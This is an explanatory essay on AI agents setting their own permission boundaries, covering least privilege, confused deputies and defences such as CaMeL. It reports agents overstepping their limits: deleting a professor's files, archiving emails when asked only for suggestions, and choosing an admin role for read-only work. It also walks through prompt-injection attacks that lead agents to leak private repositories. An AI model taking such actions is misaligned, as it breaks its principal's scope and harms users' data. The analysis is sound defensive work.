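# When should a capable AI agent be trusted to set its own permission boundaries?

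## What does it mean for an agent to set its own permission boundaries?

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is an ordinary program with a description that the model can read. It might search a mailbox, edit a file or run commands on a computer. The user states the task in plain language, and the model calls tools in a loop, reading the result of each call before choosing the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. That single request leads the agent to search the user's email, retrieve messages and write to the user's disk.

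The model only produces text, which other software turns into operations. Most of these operations require a credential, meaning a password, key or access token that the mailbox or file server accepts as proof that the request is legitimate. Agents run largely on systems designed for human users and fixed programs, so the credential is often the user's own, though an organisation can give the agent a separate identity. Somebody has to decide what the credential should give access to. An agent capable enough to do the task may also be able to make part of that decision, but whether it should be allowed to depends a good deal on which part.

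### Permission without authorisation

The principal, as used here, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and who can give it authority. The word comes from the law of agency. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI the American Law Institute's definition, under which an agent acts on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Security engineers use the word differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity inside a computer system that receives authorisations, which would make the agent itself a principal.

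A permission is an operation that the surrounding system lets the agent perform on a resource, such as reading a folder or deleting from it. Authority is broader and covers everything the agent can bring about, directly or through other programs. For example, if an agent has permission only to write to a code repository, but a build server runs that code using the server's own passwords, the agent's authority includes much of what the server can do. Scope is what the principal has authorised for the task, whether or not any system enforces it. The permission boundary separates what the agent can do without further approval from what it cannot.

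An agent's permissions can allow actions that fall outside the scope of its task. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026), reported that Anthropic's Claude deleted files belonging to William Baude, who teaches at the University of Chicago. Claude was supposed to renumber pages, but it deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, which nobody had asked it to do. An agent oversteps when it acts outside the scope its principal gave it, whether or not harm follows, so it doesn't matter here that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

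Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a milder case. A user called Emily asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but while preparing it, the agent also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional emails. Emily loses nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions, and the mailbox had no access control to stop the agent from doing more.

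Written instructions are also vaguer than access controls. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post by Anthropic's engineers about the company's coding agent, describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a parallel version of a codebase). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Whoever sets a permission boundary therefore has to translate a vague request into an exact rule. The agent can overstep if the rule is too loose, and gets stuck on work the principal plainly wanted done if it is too strict.

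### What computer security supplies

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, pictured the permissions in a computer as a table, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context in which a program runs. Each column stands for an object, such as a file. The cell where they meet lists what a program in that domain may do to that object: read it, write to it and so on. (A system that stores the table row by row gives each program a list of capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both name a resource and permit its use.)

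Lampson also wrote rules for changing the matrix. A domain with "owner" access to a file can add entries anywhere in that file's column. A domain with "control" over another domain can remove entries from that domain's row. A domain can pass on its own access only if the entry has a copy flag. Without this restriction, a half-debugged subordinate program could give access away to anyone. In these terms, an agent's permissions are a row of the matrix, and an agent that sets its own boundary is editing its own row.

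Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Misuse is also easier to trace, because fewer programs could have been responsible. People seldom follow the principle. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more privilege than they needed.

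A table of permissions has no effect until something checks it. Saltzer and Schroeder imagined a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard, and they wanted the guard to check every access. For an AI agent, the guard is the enforcement point, a component that checks each action against the policy (the written rules on which actions to allow, refuse or send for approval). It sits outside the model because a model's behaviour is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit.

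Attackers can try to redirect an agent by planting text in material it reads, which is called prompt injection. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes a demonstration in which an attacker opens an issue, a public bug report or request, on a user's public code repository. The user's agent reads the issue because it handles new ones. The agent works through the user's own account, so it can also reach the user's private repositories, and the planted text can direct it to read them and publish what it finds. Telling agents to ignore every instruction they come across would not work, because an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an honest issue may properly send it to look at a second one.

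### Proposing, deciding and enforcing

Setting a permission boundary involves three jobs: proposing it, deciding whether to approve it, and enforcing it. Parkinson and colleagues give each job to a different component. The planner, the part of the agent that chooses actions, requests access. A separate program, the issuer, decides on the request and issues a short-lived credential if it approves. The resource, such as GitHub, then refuses any call the credential does not cover. They treat the planner and everything it has read as possible adversaries.

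An agent sets its own boundaries to the extent that its proposals take effect without another person or model deciding on them. An agent that only proposes is asking for permission, even if the decision is made by a different AI model. In Anthropic's auto mode, for example, a second model judges the agent's riskier actions before they run. The engineers show this model the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. They remove the agent's own prose so that the agent can't persuade the model to approve an action, and they remove tool results because planted text would arrive there.

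Something outside the agent should enforce its permission boundaries, however much say the agent has in setting them. If the agent enforced them itself, the same model that misread an instruction would also have to catch the misreading. For a similar reason, self-restraint does not change the boundary. An agent that has permission to delete files but doesn't delete them is rightly staying within scope, but it could still delete them if it later misreads an instruction or follows a planted one.

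### Five arrangements

Parkinson and colleagues use the same example to illustrate every degree of self-direction. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol, a standard for how agents find and call tools. The user signs in with an older, broad type of access token, which gives the agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, on every repository the user can access. The agent's task is to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository.

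The decisions open to the agent fall into three groups: narrowing, which only removes authority; widening, which adds any authority; and the ceiling, a limit set by others that the agent's requests and policies cannot exceed. Handing these decisions to the agent one at a time gives five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who decides on narrowing | Who decides on widening | Who sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
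| Others fix everything | Others | Others, between tasks | Others |
| The agent may narrow | The agent | Others, between tasks | Others |
| The agent may request widening | The agent | Others, when the agent asks | Others |
| The agent may widen under a ceiling | The agent | The agent, up to the ceiling | Others |
| The agent may change the ceiling | The agent | The agent | The agent |

When others set all of an agent's permissions, the owner picks a token before the agent starts, and the token stays the same until the task is over. A fixed token can still be broad. The one with 40 tools is an example, and probably a common one. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a newer type of token that allows only reading, and only on the one repository, would have prevented the attack through the planted issue. But the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and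 the one after that may involve another repository. The owner has to issue a new token each time or settle for the broad one.

An agent that is allowed to narrow its own permissions can start with the broad token, read the request for a summary, and swap the token for one that covers only two tools on one repository. GitHub can already issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. The swap limits the agent only if it cannot undo the swap alone. If the old token is still in a file the agent can open, the agent has as much authority as before.

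Under the requesting arrangement, the agent begins with the two read-only tools. When the user turns to the failing build, the agent asks for write access to the code. The owner or another model then grants or refuses the request, or a rule the owner wrote earlier settles it. The agent has some influence over the decision through what it asks for and how it explains the need, but it cannot override a refusal.

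Under a ceiling, an agent can widen its own permissions without that outside judgement, up to a limit. Parkinson and colleagues build the limit in two layers, an "envelope" set by the owner and a "ceiling" set by the organisation's security staff. Both are ceilings in the table's sense, because the agent cannot exceed either. In their example, a user works with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. The envelope lets the agent read and write code in all 50 and open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. The security staff's ceiling rules out deletion, administrative changes, and any session that combines untrusted text, private data and a channel to the outside. To fix the build, the agent takes read access first and write access six minutes later, then gives up both after another six minutes. Each widening also uses part of a budget, and a request that exceeds what is left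 goes to the owner, so an agent that asks for a lot has to request permission again.

The same worked example, a simulation with made-up parameters, includes an attack. While the agent is writing a summary, a planted issue redirects it, and it obtains read access to eight private repositories that the summary doesn't need before the budget stops it. The ceiling blocks the pull request through which the agent would have published the private code. An owner who chooses this arrangement should expect that the agent may go well outside its scope even when the ceiling can prevent the worst outcome.

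In the last arrangement, the agent can also rewrite the envelope and the list of forbidden combinations. The enforcement point still works, but it enforces whatever the agent last wrote. An owner can create this arrangement by accident. Suppose the file that lists what the coding assistant may request is stored in one of the 50 repositories. An agent that can write to that repository can expand what it may request, even if the owner believes it can't. The default rules of Anthropic's auto mode block an agent from modifying its own permission settings.

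Saltzer and Schroeder had already described how to check for this problem, using the example of a user named O'Hara. To learn whether O'Hara can reach a file, one must check whether he has access now, whether he may change the file's access rules, whether he may change who is entitled to change those rules, and so on up the chain. An owner who wants to know which of the five arrangements an agent is really in has to check the agent's permissions in the same way.

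### Why the question arises now

In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that protection systems become much more complex once running programs can request changes in access. For most software, designers could keep such requests few because they knew in advance what a program was for. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app has a more or less fixed purpose, its developer selects permissions from a list, the user sees them when installing it, and an analyst can read the code to check that the app needs them.

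An agent chooses its steps while it runs, so it has no fixed program to read. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a browser agent whose user asks it to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site, saying that the work is done. The least privilege for that task is access to only that issue's page and comment box within the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. If the issue depends on a second one, a good summary may need a page that neither the user nor the owner had in mind.

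One response is to erase the agent's working context and determine its permissions again for each task. That is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned and can't accommodate needs that appear halfway through a task. The alternative is to revise the permissions while the agent works, when its context already contains text from strangers. The agent is then often the first to find out what the task requires, but it does so by reading pages where an attacker could have planted an instruction.

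## What do fixed rules written by others achieve, and where do they fail?

An agent that learns what a task requires by reading untrusted pages is poorly suited to setting its own permissions. The simplest response is for people to write the rules before the agent starts and for a component outside the model to enforce them. The argument for this approach has three premises: an agent's judgement can be corrupted by what it reads or by its own aims, a rule enforced outside the model holds whatever the model does, and people can inspect and test such a rule before relying on it.

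### How an agent's judgement goes wrong

Researchers have measured prompt injection more thoroughly than other causes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09%, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. With a second model reviewing actions, the rates fell to 5.83% and zero.

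The premise is therefore weaker than it used to be, at least for some models. But Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and a real attacker would tune them against the current one. Even a 0.09% success rate is about one attempt in 1,100, and an attacker can afford many attempts if planting text on a web page costs almost nothing.

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker involved. OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how optimising an agent to finish the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In an example from Anthropic's own offices, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The role included billing access, so it would have completed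 the task, but a reviewing model blocked the action.

### What outside enforcement requires

The standard for an enforcement point comes from military computing. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and Anderson (1972) warned in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that a hostile user who could write programs might "simply modify an operating system to by-pass or suspend security controls". An agent that can run code is in much the same position. Security engineers call an adequate enforcement point a reference monitor, and it must meet three requirements: the system invokes it on every access, the programs it restrains cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

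An enforcement point that meets these requirements can hold the ceiling even if an attacker controls everything the planner does, as Parkinson and colleagues show for their design. Their most demanding assumption is that everything the agent can do goes through the program that issues credentials. A password left in a readable file or a tool server that keeps an old token breaks this assumption.

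Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, found a gap of this kind in GitHub's automation service. The service runs workflows, scripted jobs that build or test code in a series of steps, and many steps run components written by strangers. A developer could pass a secret, such as a password, to one step only. But GitHub's software decrypted all the secrets a workflow used and put them in a folder every step could read. The developer's restriction was sensible, but nothing enforced it when other steps opened the folder. GitHub told the researchers that this was intentional for the time being and that it planned to restrict access later.

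Tampering is the more obvious danger when an agent helps set its own permissions. Amazon's cloud guidance, *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, lists the lack of a permissions ceiling as a common design error, because it lets agents create or modify access policies and escalate their own privileges. Christodorescu and colleagues classify one of their 11 real attacks, in which the coding agent Amp ran arbitrary commands, as a failure of tamper resistance.

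An enforcement point must also receive actions in a form that a rule can describe. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the web requests the clicks produce, because those requests indicate what the action does. It relies on website developers to describe what their sites' requests do.

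Even then, the guarantee covers only what the rule forbids. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a malicious step that has no permission to change a repository but can still alter files in the job's shared workspace. A later step that does have permission then saves the altered files to the repository, even though both steps stay within their permissions.

### What people can check in advance

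Anderson was sceptical of "tiger teams", groups that attack a system to test its security. Every team he knew of had broken in. He argued that a failed attack would not have shown that the system was secure, because the result depended on the team's skill. The same limit applies to testing an AI model with attacks. Trębacz and colleagues use a second model to review risky actions. They don't expect this kind of system to give deterministic guarantees, since their own testers found ways to mislead it.

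A written rule can be tested differently, because a person or a program can work through everything it allows. Parkinson and colleagues have not yet built their credential issuer, but they propose checking it against every possible sequence of requests up to some length. The check would either confirm that the guarantees hold or return the shortest sequence that breaks them.

Granite, a working system, shows how well fixed rules can do in favourable conditions. It gives each step of a GitHub job its own permissions and never lets an untrusted step hold the real token. In tests by Moazen and colleagues, Granite stopped ten kinds of attack reproduced across 42 jobs that had more permission than they needed. It also removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. Each step took 7.9% longer on average, and every job that ran normally without Granite still worked, except one that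 Granite blocks by design.

Those conditions include a workflow file that lists in advance what will run and what will trigger it. One popular component, which lists changed files, needs permission to read pull requests if a pull request started the job, but needs no permission if a push of new code started it. A developer can write a separate rule for each case because both triggers are in the file. An agent that takes requests in plain language has no file that lists its tasks and triggers in advance.

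### Rules that grant too much

People who write rules in advance tend to grant far more access than a program uses. The best-known evidence is Koishybayev and colleagues' finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows were over-privileged, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Every workflow receives a token, and GitHub's default at the time let the token write to the repository. Developers could narrow the token's permissions by adding a permissions field to the workflow file, but only 900 workflows (0.2%) had one. The 99.8% is therefore essentially the share of workflows whose developers had left the default alone.

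The permissions field was also new. GitHub (2021) introduced it that April, and Koishybayev and colleagues drew their list of repositories from activity up to July. They reasoned from least privilege that such automation shouldn't be able to change code, without measuring what each workflow needed. Their method also favoured repositories where workflows had left visible activity, and some of those workflows presumably did need write access.

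Later counts are lower, though they measure different things. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) found that 71.2% of 382 sampled workflows declared no permissions. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a repository or its organisation can set a read-only default. Moazen and colleagues examined 12,915 jobs from GitHub's most popular repositories and judged 46.3% over-privileged.

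Neglect explains only part of that 46.3%, because GitHub lets developers set permissions for a job but not for a step within it. Moazen and colleagues describe a job whose three steps fetch the code, list the changed files and post comments on the pull request. Only the third step needs permission to write to pull requests, but a developer who follows GitHub's advice has to give it to all three. An attacker who took over the second step could then approve pull requests. In March 2025 attackers took over the component used in the second step and made it print credentials into public logs, which affected an estimated 23,000 repositories. The developer could split the steps into separate jobs, but jobs don't share files by default, so the workflow becomes harder to maintain.

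Cloud accounts have a similar problem. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* draws on more than 500 risk assessments and is the source of the claim that identities, meaning the accounts of both people and programs, use 1% of their permissions. More than 60% of those identities had used no permissions in 90 days, which must lower the figure considerably. An unused permission may also be necessary, for example to restore a backup after a failure.

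Still, identities have continued to hold many more permissions than they use. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, and its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* put the share of permissions used at 2%. Microsoft was selling a product to close this gap, so it had a reason to publicise the problem.

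I think it is easy to see why rule writers err on the generous side.

A permission that is too narrow causes an error the same day, while one that is too broad has no visible effect until something goes wrong. AWS describes the usual sequence for agents: an agent hits an access error, someone widens its permissions without asking whether it should have that access, and nobody removes the added permissions afterwards.

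### Users who loosen strict rules

Strict rules can fail because users get around them. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs the user's approval for anything else, including many ordinary network requests. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits or write exceptions that are much too broad. At OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts Codex with its checks off.

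Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written rules. Either way, the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

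According to the same post, 62% of users had gone further and either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with a reviewing model, so they support a decision it had already made. But OpenAI saw the same behaviour among its own staff, who presumably understood the risk.

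These users had a practical reason to switch the rule off. A rule that stops an agent every few minutes, mostly for harmless actions, makes long unattended work impossible. How well a strict rule protects an owner therefore depends partly on whether the people working under it can switch it off.

### Mandatory and discretionary control

Designers of shared computers faced the same question decades ago. Under discretionary access control, as Saltzer and Schroeder define it, a file's creator may change who has access to it. Under mandatory access control, which they call nondiscretionary, a central authority sets rules the creator cannot relax.

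Suppose an officer with a Top Secret clearance owns one secret file and one unclassified file. Discretionary control lets the officer copy text from the first to the second. It also lets any program the officer runs do the same, including one in which someone else has hidden instructions. Mandatory control blocks the copy in both cases. The officer loses some freedom, but a corrupted program can no longer use the officer's permissions to copy secret text into the unclassified file.

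The settings of a coding agent are mostly discretionary, since users are entitled to write a broad rule allowing Python. Auto mode adds something closer to mandatory control. While it is on, Anthropic suspends any allow-rule broad enough to run arbitrary code. But the rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Taking that choice away would make the control fully mandatory, but users now rely on switching modes when the rules get in their way.

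Mandatory rules also obstruct legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues bar an agent from combining untrusted text, private data and an outside channel within a single session. The ban still applies after the agent gives up access to the private data, because the data may still be in its context. A developer therefore can't have the agent move some private code into a public repository unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the material first.

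### Are these only failures of upkeep?

A defender of fixed rules can reply that all this evidence concerns badly maintained rules. Nobody had narrowed the GitHub tokens, removed the idle cloud accounts, or stopped users from allowing all of Python. Better defaults and regular reviews would fix these problems without giving the agent any say.

The reply is largely right for GitHub workflows, where three fixed rules help. GitHub (2023) made read-only tokens the default for new organisations and for new repositories in personal accounts, which corrects the main cause of the 99.8% figure. Later that year, GitHub (2023) released a tool that monitors a workflow run and recommends the minimum permissions. Granite deals with the remaining problem of steps that share a job's permissions.

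But progress has been slow even on GitHub. The new default left existing organisations and repositories unchanged, and GitHub noted when it released its tool that a significant number of workflows still had full write access they didn't need. The reply is weaker for cloud accounts, because there are so many permissions to maintain. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 across the main cloud platforms and called least privilege at that scale "nearly impossible to do manually".

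Fixed rules are weakest for general-purpose agents. Tools that recommend permissions base their recommendations on past use, which works for a workflow because tomorrow's run will resemble today's. But if an agent has spent a month summarising issues, a policy based on its logs would block it the first time it was asked to fix a build. If the agent had overstepped during that month, the policy might also allow the extra access as though the agent had needed it. AWS recommends reviewing permissions every quarter, but an agent's task can change several times in an afternoon. More diligent upkeep wouldn't solve this, because nobody writing the rules knows what the agent will be asked to do next.

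Fixed rules work better for prohibiting actions that no task should involve than for specifying what a particular task needs. For example, a rule can forbid an agent from raising the limit on its own permissions or deleting an organisation's backups. People can write such rules without foreseeing the task, and such rules seldom interfere with ordinary work, so users have less reason to disable them.

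Some prohibitions still need judgement to apply. Anthropic tells its reviewing model never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside party. But the same upload command can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code goes. Anthropic's system therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before the command runs. An ordinary program can look up whether a repository is public, but a model may still have to decide whether a particular file is confidential.

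## What is the confused-deputy problem, and how far do capabilities solve it?

A fixed rule usually determines whether an agent may perform an action, regardless of who wanted it. Attackers can exploit this when an agent holds one person's credentials and reads another person's text. Security engineers call a program exploited this way a confused deputy. It is a deputy because it uses authority that others gave it, and confused because someone who lacks that authority gets it to act for them.

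### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could give it the name of a file in which to write debugging output.

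Tymshare's staff wanted to know which language features people used, so they had the compiler record this in a statistics file. The file was in a system directory that also held the company's billing records, and the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file there. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had a licence for the directory, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

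Hardy points out that the code for debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the licence. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

The obvious repairs don't work. Restricting the compiler to the customer's own directory would remove a useful feature. Blocking only debugging output to the system directory would still affect people who might have a legitimate reason to send it there. Checking for the billing file's name would protect only one of several sensitive files. Checking the customer's own rights on every write would protect the billing file, but would also stop the compiler from updating the statistics file, which customers weren't allowed to change.

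Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own licence or the customer's authority. A request to open the billing file on the customer's authority then correctly failed. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and the system had kinds of authority other than file access. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen logical operators. Each new clause either loosened the rule, which made a secure program insecure, or tightened it, which broke a legitimate program.

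### Access lists and capabilities

Many systems give each resource an access-control list, which states who may do what to that resource. The list is one column of Lampson's access matrix. At Tymshare, the billing file's column would have shown that the compiler could write to it. The system therefore allowed the compiler's request to write to the file, without checking where the compiler got the file's name.

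The compiler was using ambient authority, which a program has because of the user it runs as and can use just by naming a resource. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) compares it to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, so it cannot indicate whose authority it intends to use.

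A capability combines the name of a resource with the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory. A customer who wants debugging output has to supply a capability for the output file, which the compiler uses to write to it. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they cannot supply one. Typing the billing file's name has no effect, because the compiler no longer opens files by name.

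Miller and colleagues use the term "Equivalence Myth" for the idea that capabilities and access lists are just two ways of storing the same information, because the rows and columns of Lampson's matrix contain the same entries. An access list points from the resource to its users, so a program needs a separate system of names to indicate which resource it wants. The name can then come from one party and the right to use the resource from another, as happened at Tymshare. A capability points from the program to the resource, so whoever supplies the name must also supply the right.

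Miller and colleagues describe another difference that matters for AI agents. Administrators have to keep access lists up to date, so in practice the lists identify user accounts, which seldom change. A capability system can give each running program its own rights. An access list can't distinguish an agent running under its user's account from the user.

Capabilities don't rule out confusion completely. Miller and colleagues give the example of someone who carries labelled keys but tries every key on the ring at each door. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent all confused-deputy attacks. Capabilities stop many attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates a resource, but they don't stop some in which the attacker's input only influences which resource the deputy uses.

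Suppose the compiler legitimately held capabilities for both the statistics file and the billing file, and a number in the customer's source code determined which one it wrote to. The customer could damage the billing file without naming it or passing the compiler a capability for it. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions on programs that would prevent this, but the restrictions make the programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They instead recommend provenance tracking, which records whose input each value depends on.

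### An agent that holds its user's credentials

An AI agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds its user's credentials and reads text from people who don't have them. If a stranger's text names a private repository and the agent opens it, the agent has used the user's access rights to open a repository the stranger chose.

An AI agent is easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, though, because the compiler treated the customer's text only as a file name. A language model receives the user's request and the results of its tools together. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that any part of this material can influence the model's next action. A stranger whose text appears in a tool's results can therefore suggest a whole course of action as well as a target. The stranger doesn't need to run the agent,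 because the victim runs it.

The GitHub demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs fits this pattern closely. The user asked the agent only to look at the open issues, but a planted issue redirected it into publishing private data in a pull request.

DevClass commented in *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* that everything was "working as designed", as it was at Tymshare. The suggested precautions were to let an agent access only one repository per session and to give it a token with the least privilege it needs. Both reduce what a confused agent can do, but neither suits a task that involves both a public and a private repository.

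Researchers have since found the same weakness in one of GitHub's own products. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma Security could extract private data from GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which use AI to automate repository tasks. An attacker needed only to post one issue in a public repository.

Under Hardy's remedy, a stranger who wanted the agent to read a private repository would have to supply a capability for it with the request. Ordinary agents don't require this, because they take instructions as plain text and use whatever credentials they already have. CaMeL and Prompt Flow Integrity are two attempts to build an equivalent safeguard.

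### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program to carry out the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, for example to summarise it, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and passes the quarantined model's answers from step to step without showing them to the planning model.

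If a user asks for a summary of open issues, the program might fetch the issues, have the quarantined model summarise them, and display the result. An instruction in one of the issues can corrupt the summary, but it can't open a private repository, because no step in the program does that and the instruction can't add one.

An attacker can still exploit a fixed program if untrusted text supplies some of the details. For example, if the program sends a report to whatever email address the quarantined model finds in a document, an attacker can plant an address there. CaMeL therefore labels values with where they came from and who may read them. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

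The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but they restrict what a program may do with a value, whereas Hardy's capabilities give a program access to a resource. CaMeL's labels are closer to the provenance tracking that Rajani and colleagues recommend.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in published tests, but agents using it complete considerably fewer tasks. The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks, such as handling email and making bank payments, and a set of planted attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that with an adapted version of CaMeL's released code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59, though a small share of attacks succeeded. The figure of 29 may understate what CaMeL can do, since the paper promotes a competing design and its test required changes to CaMeL's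 code.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models and switched off the label policies to isolate the effect of separating the plan from the data. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

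On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the improvement came from older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, whereas GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark's attacks may be too weak.

Newer attacks suggest they are right to be cautious. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), none of a selection of AgentDojo's original attacks worked against a recent model, but 17.5% of newly generated ones did. CaMeL reduced that to 2.5% while completing 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, let 7.5% of attacks through but completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have stopped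 only two more attacks than PromptArmor. An owner with little to lose might reasonably prefer PromptArmor. But PromptArmor depends on a model recognising each attack, while CaMeL prevents planted text from adding steps to the plan even if the text goes undetected.

### Why CaMeL fails ordinary tasks

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. When the result of one tool call shows that another is needed, an ordinary agent would make the extra call, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allows for it. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

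These failures affect who should set an agent's permissions. CaMeL gets its security by deciding what the agent will do before the agent reads anything untrusted, but for some tasks, such as summarising an issue that depends on another, the agent can't know what the task requires until it has started.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent, summarises them, and asks a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. They planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. CaMeL protected each agent separately, and the coordinating and database agents kept to their programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, which carried the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The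 messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the instruction and added that email to its program.

The repair gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps tool output out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against this version, but task completion on AssetOpsBench fell by another 3.2 percentage points.

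Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program runs. Suppose the planning model writes a program that alerts the security team if an issue is urgent and closes the issue if it isn't. Whoever wrote the issue can influence which happens. Rajani and colleagues' proof concerns this kind of influence, though CaMeL at least limits the attacker to options that the planning model wrote down.

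### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues' design, Prompt Flow Integrity, divides the work between two agents with different credentials. The trusted agent has the user's full access but reads only trusted material. The untrusted agent reads everything else and, by default, has no access to tools.

When a tool returns untrusted text, the system stores it and shows the trusted agent only a reference, such as "#DATA0". The trusted agent can use the reference in a tool call without seeing the text. It can also ask the untrusted agent a question about the text, such as when and where a conference will take place, and receives the answer as another reference.

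The trusted agent chooses its actions one at a time, so it doesn't have to commit to a complete program as CaMeL does. The system alerts the user before untrusted data enters an operation that the untrusted agent couldn't perform itself, and before the trusted agent follows untrusted text as an instruction. Each alert shows the text, its source and its intended use, and the user decides whether to proceed.

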